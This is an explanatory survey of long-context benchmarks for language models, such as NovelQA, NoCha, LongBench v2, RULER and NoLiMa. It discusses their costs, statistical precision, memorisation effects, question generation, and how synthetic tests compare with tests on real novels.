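Question writers earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, with up to 50 more for a long document and 50 more for difficulty. A question qualified for the difficulty bonus only if at least two of the three models failed it and the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes. Reviewers earned 25 yuan per question. In the manual review, they rejected 4% of submissions for breaking the rules, 7% for being too easy and 4% for having a wrong answer. Collecting the questions took more than two months.

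The experts answered 53.7% correctly, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o, the best model that answered without extended reasoning, scored 50.1%. These scores are from 2024, and newer models have very probably passed them. Bai and colleagues conclude that o1-preview surpassed human experts, but the experts did not have time to read the documents. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, while a document of median length takes 3.6 hours, so the human score mostly measures how well someone can search an unfamiliar text in a hurry.

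The experts' scores by difficulty are also partly circular, because Bai and colleagues used the experts' failures to decide which questions were hard. The experts answered 100% of the easy questions correctly and 25.1% of the hard ones. A fairer comparison would use people who had read the documents, as NovelQA and NoCha did.

### How precise a score is

Expensive questions mean small benchmarks, and small benchmarks give imprecise scores. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

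margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table gives the margin for a score of 50%, where it is widest.

| Questions | Where a test of this size occurred | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | SagaScale questions in *MEMENTO* | ±16.1 |
| 100 | NovelQA's human test | ±9.8 |
| 503 | LongBench v2 | ±4.4 |
| 2,305 | NovelQA | ±2.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. In LongBench v2, o1-preview's four-point lead over the experts is smaller than the margin on either score. When two models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question usually measures the difference more precisely than comparing their overall scores, because some of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out.

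The formula assumes that one answer reveals nothing about the next, which isn't true of questions about the same book. A model that has memorised *Les Misérables* will do better on all the questions about it. A model that receives the wrong text, as happened with eight books in NarrativeQA, will do worse on all of them. A standard correction replaces n with a smaller, effective number of questions:

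effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per book, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same book. It is 0 if the book makes no difference and 1 if a model always gets all of a book's questions right or all of them wrong. NovelQA has about 26 questions per book. If ρ were 0.1, the effective number would be:

2,305 / (1 + 25 × 0.1) = 659

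The margin would then be ±3.8 points instead of ±2.0. The human test is less reliable because its 100 questions cover only five novels. With the same ρ, the margin around the human score of 90% would grow from ±5.9 to ±10 points.

Writing more questions about the same books hardly improves the precision of a benchmark score. Even an unlimited number of questions about NovelQA's 89 novels would leave a margin of error of ±3.3 points if ρ, the correlation between a model's results on questions about the same book, is 0.1. More precision requires more books, and so more people who have read them.

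*STAGE* allows for this by calculating its confidence intervals from whole films. In this kind of calculation, a program draws films at random from the collection, allowing repeats, and keeps all the questions about each one. It computes the score, repeats the process many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. A few unusually easy or hard films make the interval wider.

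### Old books can be shared and new ones can't

Benchmark makers can publish an out-of-copyright novel along with their questions, so anyone can repeat the test. But models have probably trained on the novel, and on essays, summaries and film versions of it. A new novel avoids most of this problem at first, but the makers have to buy it and can't share it with anyone else.

NovelQA has 1,640 questions on 65 public-domain novels and 665 on 24 copyrighted ones. Wang and colleagues released all the questions but only the public-domain texts, so other researchers have to find the copyrighted novels themselves, possibly in a different edition. The team also withholds the test answers and scores submissions on its own website, reporting separate results for the public-domain novels and the whole set.

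SagaScale similarly published its questions, the public-domain novels and a record of which answers each model got right, but not the copyrighted books, which the team had taken from the web. Someone who wants to use the 55 questions about *The Three-Body Problem* needs a copy of the novel.

*STAGE* follows NarrativeQA in publishing links to its scripts instead of the original text. Users download each script from its source, and a program prepares it for the test. The links could stop working or lead to a different draft, so the package includes information for checking the files. It also includes versions of the scripts with changed names, although these retain almost all of the screenwriters' text.

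NoCha's solution is the strictest, because the team keeps both the recent novels and their claims private.

A commercial model may block questions about a book even when researchers have permission to share it. Gemini 1.5 blocked questions about 29 of NovelQA's novels, only 14 of which were under copyright. Wang and colleagues could not find out why.

### How much models remember

The simplest way to check whether a model has memorised a book is a closed-book test. The table below compares NovelQA scores with and without the novel. The gains shown are the differences between the two scores, because the printed gains are somewhat different and don't match the paper's main results.

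| Model | Multiple choice, no book | With book | Gain | Open answers, no book | With book | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.94% | 71.80% | 10.9 | 34.30% | 46.88% | 12.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.77% | 66.84% | 15.1 | 22.36% | 46.04% | 23.7 |
| InternLM2 20B | 33.05% | 49.18% | 16.1 | 15.51% | 32.37% | 16.9 |
| InternLM2 7B | 33.58% | 43.51% | 9.9 | 14.12% | 30.90% | 16.8 |

Giving GPT-4 up to 128,000 tokens of the novel improved its multiple-choice score by only 11 points. Not all of the 60.94% came from memory, since guessing alone would score 25%. If GPT-4 either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options, it knew about 48% of the answers:

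(60.94 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 48%

The true share is probably lower. GPT-4 got only 34.30% right when it had to write the answer, so on multiple-choice questions it was probably also ruling out unlikely options.

Memory also affects the ranking. GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 by five points on multiple choice with the book, but by nine without it. As a share of the questions each model got wrong without the book, the gain from having it was 28% for GPT-4 and 31% for Claude 2.1 on multiple choice, and 19% and 31% on open answers. GPT-4's higher scores therefore don't show that it was better at reading novels. It gained less partly because its smaller context window often held only part of the book.

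Later benchmarks were harder to answer from memory. On LongBench v2, four of the five models tested without the documents scored between 25.8% and 30.0%, close to guessing, and GPT-4o scored 33.1%. On questions about single documents, a category that includes novels and research papers, GPT-4o scored 40.0% without the text and 48.6% with it. It probably scored this well without the text because its training data included some of the documents or because the options were easy to narrow down.

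In *STAGE*, removing the screenplay lowered accuracy on cross-scene questions by 41.7 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The best models scored just over 60% with the screenplay, so they could have answered only about 20% of the questions correctly from memory. These questions have no answer options to guess from and often concern details that film reviews would leave out.

Karpinska and colleagues object that a low closed-book score does not prove that a book was absent from a model's training data. A model may be unable to say where Ilse hid the key without the text of *The Harbour Clock*, but partial memorisation could still help it find the passage once the book is in its context window. A closed-book test measures only the facts a model can produce without the text, so it sets a lower limit on how much memorisation helps. The researchers prefer to test models on books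 published after their training ended.

### Changed names, new books and filtered questions

**Changed names.** GPT-4 Turbo recognised novels in InfinityBench despite their changed names, but that doesn't prove that recognising a novel helps a model. *STAGE* tested this directly by giving models each script in two versions that differed only in names specific to the film. A program made the same name changes in the questions, the reference answers and the judge's evidence.

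Changing the names had small effects. When models updated characters' states, their scores moved in opposite directions under the two conditions, and every 95% interval included zero. The effects on the questions across scenes were also small and uncertain. When models spoke as a character, the main changes were slight shifts in how well they fitted the character and stayed within what the character knew.

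The models may not have relied on memory, or they may have recognised the films from the plot in both versions. Comparing the paired scripts can't show which is true. For questions across scenes, the large drop without the screenplay favours the first explanation, because models that could answer from memory would have done much better without the text. Changing names is easy once a program has a list of them, but it removes only one of many clues to a film's identity.

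A model can't have memorised a novel published after its training ended, so benchmarks can use new books. Some of NoCha's annotators worked from advance copies. This protection weakens as newer models are trained on later text, and LooGLE's documents and NoCha's first novels have probably lost it already.

The direct cost of replacing a book is low. Fifteen pairs of claims at $3 to $5 each come to $45 to $75, plus the price of the new book. Finding someone who has just read it and checking the claims takes time. New books also make scores from different years hard to compare, because the questions change as well as the models.

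The kind of question may matter as much as the book's age. Models did no better on NoCha's four classics than on its recent novels, although they had surely seen a lot of writing about *The Great Gatsby*. Essays about a famous book rarely show whether a detailed claim about one of its scenes is true. This evidence is limited, though, because NoCha has only 63 pairs about classics.

The third approach, filtering, keeps the old books and removes the questions that models can answer without them. SagaScale started with 11,584 machine-written questions and kept 1,124. It removed most of the others because at least one of four strong models had answered them from memory. The filters kept 8% of the English questions and 13% of the Chinese ones. Without the books, the best score on the remaining questions was 11.7%, by OpenAI's o1, which was not used for filtering.

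Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of those four, so it had already failed every remaining question once. Yet it scored 10.4% when the team asked them again with the same instructions, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. A model that recalls a fact in half of its attempts has a 50% chance of missing it on one attempt, but only a 3% chance of missing it on five in a row. Repeating the filter would make it stricter but leave fewer questions.

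The filter can also increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions includes 10 with wrong reference answers, and models can answer 90% of the other 990 from memory. The filter leaves 99 sound questions. It probably also keeps all 10 faulty ones, because a model that knows the book won't give the wrong reference answer. If so, the share of faulty questions rises from 1% to about 9%. SagaScale's web check removes many errors before this stage, but this effect is a good reason to have people check the remaining questions.

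Of the three methods, filtering has the strongest evidence for a benchmark that anyone can download, because the remaining closed-book score is low and easy to measure again. It still needs repeating for each new generation of models. New books give better protection while they stay new. Changing names helps alongside either method, but InfinityBench shows that it is not enough on its own.

### Whether models can write the questions

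Filtering on this scale is practical only if questions are cheap, since a project that paid people for 11,584 questions could hardly discard nine tenths of them. The machine-written questions that survived are good. The *SagaScale* team found 95 fully correct questions in a sample of 100, which gives a 95% interval of about 89% to 98%, so the whole benchmark could contain from 25 to 125 faulty questions.

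LongBench v2's expensive, human-written questions were not measurably better. In a sample of 70, Bai and colleagues found 68 fully correct (97%, with a confidence interval of about 90% to 99%). They also searched the web for up to 15 minutes per question and found answers to only three. In both projects, the researchers checked their own benchmark, and independent reviewers might have been stricter.

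Models need a good deal of help to write reliable questions about long scripts. In a five-script trial, *STAGE* reports that the script supported 62.5% of the answers when a model wrote tasks from the text alone, and 94.2% when the model also had prepared records of events and characters. The share of tasks with story-logic errors fell from 36.0% to 5.8%. Even with the records, reviewers had to correct or replace 6.6% of the draft questions in the full benchmark. Checking a question takes much less work than writing one, but reviewers still need to know the story.

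Questions written by a model can be poor tests even when they are correct. Karpinska and colleagues warn that a model may write questions that it and related models find easy. They cite another benchmark in which GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers and then achieved one of the highest scores. They also criticise LooGLE for using GPT-3.5 to write the summaries behind its masked-name task, because that model was a poor summariser.

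The rules that make automatic question generation reliable also limit the kinds of questions it can produce. SagaScale accepts only short, objective answers, and its popularity filter can discard questions that connect several facts. One question it removed asks for the city where Gaston de Lancy, a character in *The Trail of the Serpent*, is buried, described as the place where his mother lived and where someone falsely said she was ill. The wording is awkward, as the team points out, but a long-document benchmark should test whether a model can connect facts like these.

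Questions about what a book implies are harder still to automate. One of NoCha's true claims about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* describes the ghost Clover as benevolent. The novel never uses such a word, but a reader can infer it because Clover plays music to cheer up Sonya, the main character, and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim on the grounds that the text did not say so explicitly. A program that accepts only answers it can confirm in a passage or on the web could easily discard such a claim, and a model that misses the implication would not write it in the first place.

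Pham and colleagues' small model showed a similar gap, doing far better on machine-written claims than on NoCha's. On a limited budget, it may therefore be best to have models write the many questions with short, checkable answers, and have people who have read the book write questions about what it implies but doesn't state.

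## What real documents test that synthetic tests do not

A program can produce a synthetic test for almost nothing, whereas NovelQA and NoCha needed people who had read the books. The extra expense is worthwhile only if real documents test something that synthetic tests miss. GPT-4 found every hidden passkey in InfinityBench but did poorly on its questions about novels, which suggests that real documents do test something more. But newer synthetic tests are much harder than finding a passkey.

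### RULER's four families of tasks

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the needle-in-a-haystack test to 13 tasks in four families. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025), which uses the benchmark, gives the number of tasks in each family.

| Family | Tasks | What the model has to do | What the task imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needles | 8 | Find one number among decoys, or several numbers at once | Looking up facts |
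| Tracing | 1 | Read "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" in different places, then list every variable equal to 12345 | Recognising a character under different names |
| Aggregation | 2 | Find the most common words in a long list | Summarising |
| Questions | 2 | Answer a question from the right paragraphs, hidden among others | Finding a relevant passage |

In one of the aggregation tasks, a formula sets how often each made-up word occurs:

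occurrences of the word ranked k = N × k^(−α) / ζ(α)

N is the total number of words, α controls how quickly the counts fall, and ζ(α) is a constant that makes them add up to N. With 1,000 words and α = 2, the five most common words occur about 608, 152, 68, 38 and 24 times. The program turns the most common word into meaningless noise, and the model has to name the next three. To get the last of these right, it has to distinguish a word that occurs 38 times from one that occurs 24 times. A lower α makes the task harder because the counts are proportionally closer together.

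Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at six input lengths. Almost all scored nearly perfectly on the basic needle test, but most got much worse at the full set of tasks as the input grew.

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Score at 4,000 tokens | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 95.5% | 87.4% | 77.0% |
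| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 53.7% |

RULER defines a length as "effective" for a model if the model scores above 85.6% at that length, which is what the older Llama 2 7B scored at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4's effective length was 64,000 tokens, half its advertised context window. The threshold is arbitrary, but scores fall as the input gets longer regardless of where it is set.

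These models date from 2024. The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no full RULER scores, but GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a needle test with up to a million tokens, which suggests that the newer models would do far better.

Hsieh and colleagues also examined the mistakes of one open model, Yi-34B. Filling the whole input with decoy needles lowered its accuracy at 256,000 tokens by about 40 points. In the task with a list of common words, the model copied more than 80% of its output at 128,000 tokens from the worked example in the instructions.

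### What a program can control

The main strength of a synthetic test is that the same question can appear in inputs of different lengths. If a model answers it at 4,000 tokens and fails at 128,000, the added text must have caused the failure. Book benchmarks rarely allow this comparison, because longer books come with different questions. Because a program inserts the evidence at a known position, researchers can also test every position, although RULER's published scores don't separate results by position.

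A model can't have seen a synthetic test's random numbers in training, but it may have seen the older public datasets that RULER reuses for its two question tasks. As the input grew, Yi-34B's accuracy on questions approached its score with no text, and some of its wrong answers matched those it gave from memory.

Labelling costs almost nothing. RULER uses 500 examples of each task at each length:

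500 × 13 × 6 = 39,000 examples

At NovelQA's $1.52 per question, that many human-written questions would cost about $59,000, even if the annotators had already read the books. Synthetic tests are also easy to score, because a program only has to check whether the answer contains the right number or word.

### NoLiMa: evidence without matching words

In most needle tests, the question repeats words from the needle. A model asked for "the special magic number for long-context" can find that phrase and copy the number after it. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this shortcut. In one example, the needle is that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The question and the needle share no useful words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

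GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000. GPT-4o's decline can't be due to missing knowledge about opera houses, since it did so well on short texts. Models also did much better when Modarressi and colleagues put matching words back into the question.

A model can answer a question like this without connecting the right facts in the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore has models cite the needle as well as answer. In one version, a second needle supplies the missing link, and in another, that link contradicts what the model learned in training. If the text places the Semper Opera House in Hamburg, for example, a model that answers "Dresden" is relying on its training instead of the text.

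### Do synthetic scores predict realistic ones?

*HELMET* tested how well synthetic tasks predict performance on realistic ones by running 59 models on seven kinds of task. These included recalling planted facts, answering questions about long documents, summarising, ranking passages and writing answers with citations. None of the synthetic tasks' model rankings had an average Spearman correlation above 0.8 with the rankings from the realistic tasks. The simplest needle tests were poor predictors, partly because many models got perfect scores and so could not be ranked against each other. Harder synthetic tasks with more distracting text were better predictors. The realistic tasks also correlated only weakly with one another, so no single one could replace the rest.

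Five of the models tested on NoCha also have RULER scores, which allows a more direct comparison. Where a model had two NoCha results, the table shows the better one.

| Model | RULER at 128,000 tokens | NoCha, both claims right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 22.5% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 14.5% |

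Karpinska and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are not enough to evaluate reasoning about a whole book. The scores support this, since Command R got 76% on RULER but did no better than guessing on NoCha. Both tests ranked the five models in the same order, but the last three scored below NoCha's 25% chance level, where differences in score are weak evidence of differences in understanding. RULER was still a reasonable guide to which models were better, but not to whether any of them could follow a novel.

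The basic needle test was less informative. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% and Command R 98%, whereas their scores on NoCha differed by almost 18 points. The two studies used slightly different versions of GPT-4 Turbo, but that can hardly explain such a large contrast.

Newer results show that even two synthetic tests can disagree. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to help models use distant text and reports scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and one of RULER's question tasks.

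| Model | RULER questions, 4,000 → 32,000 tokens | NoLiMa, 4,000 → 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 77.0% | 36.7% → 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% → 75.4% | 30.6% → 4.0% |

At 32,000 tokens, the models score less than two points apart on RULER but 13 points apart on NoLiMa. A developer who used only RULER would think they handled long inputs about equally well.

These results fit *HELMET*'s warning but don't repeat its measurement, and no one appears to have published similar correlations for the leading models of 2026. Hsieh and colleagues themselves write that RULER should not be preferred to realistic tests such as NoCha, and that they could not check whether RULER's tasks are good substitutes for real ones. Researchers still use RULER alongside realistic tests. For example, *Predicting Future Utility* (2026), a study of how to save memory when a model reads long inputs,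 describes the two kinds of test as complementary.

### What a story adds

A planted sentence is easier to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it. In a novel, important evidence often looks like the rest of the text. Early in Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, the narrator says that the inspiration for the book would come from a drink with Henry McTavish. The remark turns out to be a clue only when McTavish is later poisoned. GPT-4o correctly judged that the book hints at the cause of death before chapter 11, but it wrongly cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon as the evidence. The narrator mentions these only as typical ingredients of a mystery's prologue.

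The same novel has an example of implication. Wyatt, a publisher, apologises to the narrator without saying why. The book soon strongly implies that he is sorry about a bad review, which everyone at that point believes McTavish wrote. GPT-4o rejected a true claim about the reason for the apology because the text didn't directly connect the apology to the review. NoLiMa also requires an inference, but the missing link is a fact about the real world. In the novel, the reader has to work out Wyatt's mistaken belief.

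Facts can also change, as when the key moves in *The Harbour Clock*. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a survey of tests for AI memory, points out that none of RULER's tasks involves an update. If X1 is 12345 at the start, it stays 12345. New information can also settle an old question. In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, either of two men could be the father of Emily's baby. Near the end, one of them, John, tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Annie's mother was the baby, so John must be the father. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim that he was, on the grounds that the book never explicitly named the father. A program could easily add simple updates to a synthetic test by giving X1 a new value halfway through, but it is much harder to automate writing a confession that settles a question from decades earlier.

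Both kinds of test can involve counting, but RULER's repeated words are identical each time, unlike the kisses in NovelQA's question about Kitty and Walter. Synthetic tests can at least measure how well a model combines many facts. In *NeedleChain* (2025), the model needs every sentence of the input to get the answer. Five models, including GPT-4o, did almost perfectly on a conventional needle test, but on NeedleChain their accuracy began to fall once there were more than ten linked facts. It was no longer high at 50 facts, although the whole text had only about 500 tokens. Some of the difficulty of counting in a novel may therefore have little to do with the novel's length.

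Writing a summary requires judging what matters. RULER instead uses a task in which the model finds the most common words, but how often something appears in a story is a poor guide to its importance. *The Harbour Clock* might mention the weather in every chapter and the brass key in only two. A reader has to understand the plot to see that the key belongs in the summary. The readers in FABLES relied on that kind of understanding when they judged what summaries had left out.

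### Is a question about one passage really a long-document question?

Most of NovelQA's questions and about half of NoCha's pairs require only one passage. These items are easier than the length of a 200,000-token novel suggests, because most of the text is irrelevant to the answer.

Omer Goldman and colleagues made this argument in *Is It Really Long Context If All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024). They object to grouping tasks together just because their inputs are long, and propose two measures of difficulty instead. Diffusion is how hard the necessary information is to find, and scope is how much of it there is. The table applies these terms to some familiar tasks.

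| | Little information needed | Much information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | A hidden passkey | The most common words in RULER's lists |
| Hard to find | Yuki and the opera house in NoLiMa | Every kiss in a novel, or a claim with evidence scattered through the book |

Adding filler text around a passage makes it harder to find, but the model still needs only that passage to answer the question. Goldman and colleagues argue that the most difficult and interesting tasks require a lot of information that is also hard to find, and that researchers have neglected these tasks.

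*UNREAL* (2026) uses one model both to select passages and to answer questions. On LOFT, a collection of search and question-answering tasks with very long inputs, the model did better with selected passages than with the full input, no matter how many passages it received. But on SagaScale, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it read the whole novel, so this result doesn't apply to every model or set of questions.

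Finding the right passage can itself require understanding. Even the NoCha pairs that need just one or two sentences were much harder for models than needle tests. NoCha's stricter scoring explains some of that difference, but models have the same problem on NoLiMa, which uses simple questions and short answers.

The kind of surrounding text also affects scores. *UNREAL* used NoLiMa to compare randomly chosen distracting passages with ones that a search had picked as likely matches for the question. The right passage was always present, but the likely matches lowered the model's score more than the random passages did, and the difference grew as the number of passages increased. A novel contains many near matches, such as other scenes in which Ilse handles a key.

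Questions about one passage can therefore be hard, and they belong in a benchmark. But its makers should report how much evidence each question needs and how well a simple search program does on it, because users can't work out either from the number of tokens in the book.

### When length hurts even though the model has the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a model can do worse on a long input even when it can repeat the evidence perfectly, a difficulty that Goldman and colleagues' two measures leave out. Du and Tian's team took short problems that models usually solve and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question. In a separate request, they asked the model to repeat the information and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure.

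With essays as filler, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 exam questions exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The essays might have distracted it, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. In one of their examples, the problem is:

x1 = 100, x2 = x1, x3 = x2 + 46. What is x3?

Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 blank tokens as filler, it repeats the problem correctly and works out that x2 is 100. But it then writes that it doesn't have the value of x2 and can't find the answer.

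Finally, they masked the filler in two open models, which excluded it from the models' calculations. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. Masking requires access to a model's inner workings, so the scores for the two commercial models are from the test with blank space.

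| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, blank space | Gemini 2.0, blank space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% | 87.8% → 80.8% | 83.2% → 89.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% | 82.4% → 81.4% | 81.9% → 78.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% | 68.3% → 65.2% | 86.0% → 84.2% |

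The case that length alone does harm is strong for the two small models, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most seven points, and Gemini got better at mathematics. Du and colleagues also did not measure how well the commercial models could repeat the evidence. They tested a Claude model too, but two of its four rows of results are identical, probably because of a copying error.

They suggest that the effect comes from how models learn to handle position in training, which would explain why its size varies so much between models. It may be even smaller in models from late 2026. But 30,000 tokens is less than a quarter of a mid-length novel, and few questions about a novel are as simple as adding three numbers.

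Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. At 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Copying out the problem helped a little even without filler, raising the score from 70.6% to 76.2%, but most of the improvement on long inputs must have come from shortening them. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks at 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. The method works only if the model copies the right text, so it suits questions about one passage better than questions about a whole book.

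### The parts of a story that benchmarks leave out

Real documents make it possible to test far more than current benchmarks do. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) drew on literary theory to list 50 tasks involved in understanding a story, and searched for benchmarks that test them. They found 78 candidates, but only 39 had data that anyone could download.

They described each task in three ways: how much of the text it concerns; whether the answer is a single value, a series that develops through the story or a general description; and whether all readers should give the same answer. Suspense, for instance, rises and falls through a story, and readers feel it differently. A benchmark with one correct suspense rating per story would fit the task on the first point but not the other two. Of the 39 benchmarks, ten fitted a task on all three points, 14 missed one, ten missed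 two and five missed all three.

Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper estimate that existing benchmarks cover only 27% of the tasks well. Nineteen benchmarks test story content, such as characters and plot, while only two test how the narrator tells the story. Almost none test surprise or curiosity, and the researchers found none that test figurative language or allusions to other works. All but two of the 39 benchmarks allow only one right answer to each question.

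The 27% figure is rough because it relies on one school of literary theory and weights every task equally. It is also weak evidence about tests on whole books, because the survey matched its tasks to benchmarks including NoLiMa, which it lists under characters' attributes, but not to NovelQA, NoCha or InfinityBench. Those three test some of what the survey found neglected, especially events, and STAGE has since added questions about causes and turning points.

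Like synthetic tests, book benchmarks such as NovelQA, NoCha and SagaScale mostly use questions with a single right answer. This makes scoring reliable, but it excludes questions on which careful readers disagree, such as whether a narrator is trustworthy. To include them, a benchmark would need answers from several readers of each book and a way to compare a model's answer with the range of theirs.
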